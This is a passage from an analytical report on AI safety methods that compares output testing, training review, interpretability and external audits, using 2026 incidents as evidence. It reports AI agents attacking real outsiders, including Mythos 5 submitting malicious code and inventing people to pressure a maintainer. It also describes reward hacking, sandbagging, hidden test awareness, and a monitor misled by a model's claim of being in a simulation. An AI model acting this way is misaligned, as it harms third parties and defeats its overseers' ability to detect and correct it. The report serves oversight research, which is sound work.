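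In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the models' cybersecurity filters, as was common in such tests. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. The alert came from its general network monitoring, because it had no monitor designed to watch the test itself.

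Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs belonged to an incident, or about one in 23,500. The two figures cover different mixtures of models and tasks, so they don't measure the same thing. But a failure that is very rare across a developer's records can be common in the situation that triggers it.

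To find an explanation, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the task with simulated tools from the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added statements to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

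Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Even so, an auditor who judged Mythos 5 by asking its opinion of the attack would have been reassured. Output tests therefore have to include long tasks in which the model can act.

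The researchers also ran into two limits of testing outputs. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They suspected that Mythos 5's safety training had affected its answers more than its conduct in long tasks, but couldn't check this without detailed information about the training.

Anthropic ran its own replays of this incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from a chosen point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This result is separate from the 82% in the simulated test.

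### Faults that Anthropic caught during training

In several cases, training review revealed a problem before it became an incident. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. As with the hard-coding in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evidence was in the training record, but this time Anthropic could remove the habit by returning to an earlier version of the model that hadn't learned it. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

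Anthropic also discovered that errors in its training software had caused it to use the chain of thought when calculating rewards in some training runs. Developers try to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. A tester who saw only the finished model would have found the mistake very hard to detect, since its likely effect is a chain of thought that looks better than it should.

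These discoveries contributed to a month-long freeze in April, during which Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

In a less dramatic example, Anthropic used internal analysis while training Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to detect when the models were aware of being graded but did not say so. Nobody has connected that finding to a specific incident it prevented.

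| Case | What earlier tests had shown | Who noticed, and from what | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o, April 2025 | Good scores, but some testers had doubts | Users, from the model's answers | A new reward from user ratings, with other training changes |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Tests of one model found frequent cheating | Hugging Face, from its system records | A test with reduced safeguards; outside assessment of the models under way |
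| Four Claude incidents, January to July 2026 | Milder recklessness and biased reasoning | Anthropic, from searches of old transcripts | An open connection, biased reasoning and recklessness; no single cause in training |
| AISI's hacking exercise, July 2026 | AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models | AISI's security staff, from network traffic | Open internet access, a very hard task and biased reasoning |
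| Notes to a reviewer, February 2026 | Model still in training | Anthropic, from training transcripts | Habits learned from certain training tasks |
| Rewards based on the chain of thought, by spring 2026 | Hard to detect from outputs | Anthropic, while reviewing its training | Errors in the training software |

### What a list of incidents leaves out

People discovered all four public cases in the table from outputs or from the traces that actions leave in logs. An incident is something a model has done, so there is always an output for somebody to notice, and faults that developers remove during training are never counted as incidents. The four cases therefore don't show that testing outputs is the best way to find serious failures.

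Suppose a group of developers' models would have 100 serious faults without safety work. Training review removes 60 of them, output tests find 25, internal analysis finds 5, and the remaining 10 cause incidents, which people discover from outputs. In a list of these incidents, every discovery would come from outputs and none from training review, even though training review stopped the most faults. The list would be the same if output tests had found 90 faults and the other methods none.

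Anthropic suspects that its work on training environments prevented worse incidents, and has some experimental evidence for this. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, none of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that better training can prevent such attacks, though researchers had designed that version to show the effect of many faulty tasks at once.

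The incidents are better evidence of what existing safeguards miss. Before AISI's exercise, Anthropic had tested Mythos 5's outputs, monitored its training and done some analysis of its internals, but none of this had led the company to expect the behaviour. The failure is therefore evidence against all three methods as Anthropic was using them, not only against output testing.

Public lists are also incomplete because companies don't disclose every incident and victims don't notice them all. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it. Philadelphia police revealed in a press release that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent police a false tip about a murder, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель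 Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. The same article reports that Transluce noticed a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents apparently linked to OpenAI.

A company that searches thoroughly tends to have a longer list of known failures than one that doesn't, even if its models behave better. METR (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders in an initial scan of its own evaluations. AISI has searched about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which drew on confidential information from four developers, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A fair comparison of methods would need records like these to include faults caught before release,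 and who found each one and how.

### Finding a failure in the logs and preventing it

A search of old transcripts can reveal a failure months after it caused harm. Anthropic found the January incident in August, and the victims it contacted about the other incidents learned of them from the company. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but the public had already been using it. These discoveries helped developers prevent later failures but did not help the people already affected.

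A monitor can prevent harm only if it detects a dangerous action before the action takes effect. Anthropic tried several monitors on its first three incidents. The cybersecurity filters on its public models would have blocked all three, but developers turn such filters off to measure what a model can do. Another classifier, which checks an agent's actions one by one, would probably have prevented the harm in two.

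A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and the monitor accepted this too. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Reading a model's reasoning often helps reviewers, but here it made the monitor more likely to accept a poor justification.

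Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents differed in many ways but all involved a lack of monitoring. Anthropic and AISI have since introduced monitors that can stop a running test. AISI (2026) also insists that test environments should prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Closing the internet connection would have protected the victims of all four Claude incidents, and nobody would have needed to understand the models to do it. But it would have left Mythos 5's biased reasoning in place, and Anthropic might have taken much longer to notice that fault, which it had not been tracking closely before it investigated the incidents.

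## What each kind of work costs and who can do it

Switching off a test's internet connection is cheap, but most safety work competes for the same staff and computing power. Whether a kind of work is a poor use of effort depends on what the next month of it would add to the work people already do. A rough estimate is

P(it finds a failure that other work would miss) × harm avoided × P(someone can act on the finding).

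Suppose another month of output testing has a 20% chance of finding a new failure that would do $1 million of harm, and a 90% chance that the developer could act on it. The month is worth 0.2 × $1 million × 0.9 = $180,000. A month of internal analysis might have only a 5% chance of finding a new failure, but that failure might do $10 million of harm. If the developer has a 50% chance of being able to act on it, the month is worth $250,000. If that chance is only 30%, because developers distrust internal evidence, the month is worth $150,000 and output testing is the better choice.

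Nobody knows the real numbers, but the last factor has already mattered. In the sandbagging game, the blue team's probe readings pointed to Cedar, which was sandbagging, but the team didn't trust the readings and gained nothing from them. Developers can also ignore evidence from outputs, as OpenAI did when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o even though some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off.

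### Why a weaker method can be worth more

The chance that a failure escapes both method A and method B is

P(A misses it) × P(B misses it, given that A has missed it).

Suppose two methods each miss 40% of failures. Together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if their misses are independent, but still 40% if they miss exactly the same failures.

Suppose a developer already uses A, which misses 40% of failures, and can add one of two methods. One is an improved version of A that misses 35% of failures, all of which A also misses. The other misses 70%, but its misses are independent of A's. Adding the improved version leaves 35% of failures undetected, while adding the weaker method leaves 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. If the costs are equal, the developer should choose the weaker method.

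Success rates for single tools, like those in *AuditBench*, don't measure how much the tools' findings overlap, because two tools that each find half the faults may find the same half. Some evidence suggests the overlap can be large. When AI agents predicted the effects of prompt edits, they got almost nothing from descriptions of a model's activations that they couldn't get from the transcript.

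Different methods can also miss the same failure because researchers apply them to the same tests. If a model attacks outsiders only during a hacking task that it can't solve, its activations during an ordinary exercise may show no sign of this. Anthropic tested Mythos 5's outputs, analysed its internals and reviewed its training, but didn't foresee its attacks on real organisations.

### The cost of testing outputs

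Karvonen and colleagues investigated odd behaviours by editing prompts, at a cost of about $1.90 per investigation with Claude Opus 4.6 as the investigator. That covered finding the behaviour ($0.20), testing edits ($0.96) and checking the conclusion ($0.75). A simpler version, with fewer experiments and fewer answers per experiment, cost about $0.90 per investigation, or about $26,000 for 28,330 investigations. A cheaper investigator model produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of what Opus cost.

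These figures leave out the cost of running the model under study. The method is also cheap partly because it selects behaviours that appear in at least 30% of a model's answers to a prompt. Finding rare failures by random testing costs far more. By the 3/p rule, a 95% chance of seeing a failure with rate p costs

3 × (cost of one test) / p.

At one cent per test, a one-in-a-thousand failure costs $30 to find and a one-in-a-million failure costs $30,000. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 100 billion uses would cost $3 billion. A test in which an agent works for hours would cost much more than a cent.

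People's time can cost more than computing. One reviewer needed two hours to identify three saboteurs among five models, using about 2,100 automatically generated transcripts. The blue team in the sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on five models and judged only two of them correctly.

### The cost of internal tools

Probes need little extra computing because they read activations the model computes anyway. Sparse autoencoders can need a lot, especially to cover a whole model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, most of them for two small Google models with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Training the set took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, and the researchers stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations. They say that requirements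 like these limit the research people can do outside industry.

For the next version, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that researchers stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much. The tools have more than a trillion parameters in total, although the largest model they analyse has 27 billion.

Researchers with a narrower question can use much less computing power. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 30 sparse autoencoders for the 9-billion-parameter model in about 60 hours on two graphics processors. It used about 500 million tokens for each, compared with 4 to 16 billion for those in the 2024 set.

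Checking the tools can take more computing time than building them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), one round of training took about 48 processor-hours, while the main evaluations took roughly 500 to 650. The difference is partly because the researchers tested each autoencoder at many points in its training and included extra training runs.

Natural-language autoencoders are expensive to use as well as to build. Anthropic says they are impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training, because they write hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe. The costs can be roughly estimated from the Opus prices that Karvonen and colleagues used, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Having the model read a 10,000-token transcript once would cost 5 cents. Writing a 300-token description of the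 activation at every token would produce three million tokens and cost $75, or 1,500 times as much. Describing only 50 of the activations, as the researchers did when they looked for signs of test awareness, would cost about 38 cents.

Researchers can spread the cost of building a tool by sharing or reusing it. Google DeepMind released its autoencoders publicly, and Karvonen and colleagues used some of them instead of training their own. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained for one model loses little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions of it. A developer could therefore use one tool to check many small updates, though this result doesn't cover an entirely new model.

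### The cost of reading training data

Using a model to read training data makes reviewing it affordable for some datasets. If a developer has 100 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, a model that costs $5 per million tokens could read them all for $500,000, and a cheaper model might do it for a small fraction of that. People would still have to check the false alarms. The 10,000 in the earlier example would take about 1,700 hours at ten minutes each.

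How much work a repair takes also depends on when someone finds the fault. When Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imagined reviewer, it discarded three days of training. If it had found the habit after release, it might have had to repeat much more of the training, and users would have kept receiving the faulty model in the meantime. Reviewing training early can therefore be more useful than running a later test that finds the same fault.

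### How safety staff divide their time

Arb Research's 2025 review gives rough estimates of how many full-time-equivalent staff work in different areas of technical AI safety.

| Area | Estimated staff |
|---|---|
| Improving models by optimising their outputs | more than 500 |
| Classifiers, monitors and other safeguards for models in use | 100 or more |
| Monitoring the chain of thought | 10–100 |
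| Reverse-engineering models | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar tools | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts in activations | 50–100 |
| Tracing behaviour to particular training data | 30–60 |
| Filtering training data | 10–50 |
| Mechanistic explanations of the kind ARC seeks | 1–10 |

The reviewers spent about two hours on each area and used only public information. The areas also overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. Neel Nanda, for example, appears under several kinds of internal analysis.

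The 500 people in the first row mostly train models to behave better, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people test outputs. Some of them would presumably do similar work even if their employer cared only about selling a good product. The row doesn't support the criticism that the field neglects models' internals, and the table also shows that internal analysis is a substantial field.

In a crowded area, another researcher is more likely to do work that others would have done anyway. That favours small areas, if the work in them has a reasonable chance of success. ARC's approach has at most about ten people working on it. Christiano gives it a low chance of success, but he expects even partial success to reduce the risk of an AI takeover slightly. A few more researchers there could contribute more than the same number would in a group of 500.

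A developer could also expand both output testing and back-end work by moving a small share of its other employees into safety, instead of moving staff between kinds of safety work. Arb Research compared five large developers and put safety teams at under 5% of all staff at one, under 1% at another, and in between at the other three.

### What outsiders can do

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) reports that outside evaluators of general-purpose AI mostly have black-box access, which lets them test a model's outputs but not analyse its internals. Evaluators with only this access have to use a different model if they want to study internals.

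Some output testing requires more than black-box access. For example, someone with an ordinary account could not have run the replays that helped explain the Claude incidents. Outsiders can do more with models whose weights are public, which helps explain why so many experiments with tools for analysing internals use Gemma, Llama or Qwen. But a tool that works on those models may not work on a developer's most capable model.

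Some black-box audits give a model files and tools and record what it does with them, so Tlaie and Farrell's description of black-box evaluation as mostly asking a machine whether it is safe is unfair. They also expect access to internals to reveal dangerous abilities however people use the model, which current tools cannot reliably do.

Tlaie and Farrell's most useful suggestion is "de facto white-box" access, which lets an evaluator run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights. An outsider could then trace activations or use gradients to search for backdoors, and the developer would have less reason to fear theft. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's offices but consider this unfeasible for now. For remote work, they recommend confidentiality agreements and technical protections such as secure enclaves, which isolate sensitive computations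 from the rest of a system.

European law already requires deep access in some other fields. Tlaie and Farrell point out that audits of very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act include access to source code and all relevant data. EU rules also require outside assessments of high-risk medical devices, and these assessments often cover algorithms and training data.

Outside auditors of AI companies usually depend on the company's consent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. Developers who grant deeper access usually do so through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Arrangements vary widely. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6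 Astra, while METR's investigation of the Claude incidents began with eight weeks of access to transcripts and staff.

Brundage and colleagues from more than 20 organisations propose regular audits with secure access to confidential information. Depending on the audit, auditors could examine a model's internals, its training and the company's records of decisions, and could interview staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors might read sensitive documents at the company's offices, or an AI system might summarise material that the company can't share directly.

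Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for developers of the most capable AI. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company more broadly. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

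They also want auditors to examine the whole company, not just its released products. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because it happened during OpenAI's internal testing of models with reduced safeguards. An auditor who tested only the public version of ChatGPT would not have examined the arrangements that failed.

For such an auditor, training records and internal incident logs may be more valuable than activations. Anthropic mistakenly used the chain of thought in calculating rewards, and someone reading its training records could have noticed this without any new interpretability tool. Access to activations becomes more valuable as the tools for reading them improve.

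### Several checks and a retraining loop

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes combining many imperfect safety methods for models about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. The developer audits a model several times during fine-tuning, using methods such as internal analysis and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If any method gives a warning, the developer looks for the cause in the training data, tasks and logs, returns to an earlier version of the model, changes the training and tries again. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model and repeats the process if new warnings appear.

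The essay accepts that no single method is reliable enough, but argues that about half a dozen good ones would be very hard to evade together. If six methods each missed 40% of faults independently, together they would miss

0.4⁶ ≈ 0.4%.

That figure depends heavily on the methods missing faults independently of one another. Suppose 10% of faults appear only in situations that nobody tests, so all six methods miss them. Even if the methods are independent on the remaining faults, together they miss about 10.1% of all faults, and adding a seventh would hardly help. Building a new kind of test situation would be a better use of the next month.

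Anthropic wrote that it had seen essentially no natural misalignment that thorough pre-release testing clearly could not have caught. The later attacks by Mythos 5 don't strictly contradict this, since a simulation produced similar behaviour once researchers knew what to simulate. But the attacks show that researchers may have methods that could detect a fault and still not use them in the right situation.

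The essay itself raises the objection that repeated checking and retraining may select for faults the checks can't see. For example, suppose each attempt at training produces a good model with probability a, a model with a fault that the checks miss with probability h, and otherwise a model with a fault that they catch. The developer keeps trying until a model passes. The chance that this model has a hidden fault is

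h / (a + h).

If a is 50% and h is 5%, this chance is 5/55, or about 9%, and the developer needs about two attempts on average. If a is 5% and h is unchanged, the chance is 50%, and the developer needs about ten attempts. A developer who needed ten attempts should trust the final model less than one who needed two, even though both models passed the same checks.

Retraining can make this worse if it removes the signs of a fault but not the fault itself, as Anthropic's training on scenes that resembled its blackmail tests seems to have done. The essay therefore recommends finding a fault's cause. It estimates, though not from an experiment, that a developer with a full set of excellent checks could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without making the checks much less reliable, while one with only two or three might go wrong after a handful of repeats.

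Anthropic proposes testing the strategy by having researchers who know all the checks try to build a harmful model that passes them. If they succeed, the developer learns which check to improve. If they fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because they may not have thought of the fault a real model has. Anthropic also expects the strategy to become less reliable once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, because they might find ways past the checks that no person would try.

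A developer can reduce the selection problem by keeping some checks out of development, much as Amodei suggests treating interpretability as a hidden exam. Outside auditors are well placed to hold these checks, because a developer that never sees them can't train against them, even by accident. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and protect them from gaming. An auditor with black-box access could hold back only tests of outputs. Independent checks on a model's activations or training would need deeper access, which developers still grant case by case.
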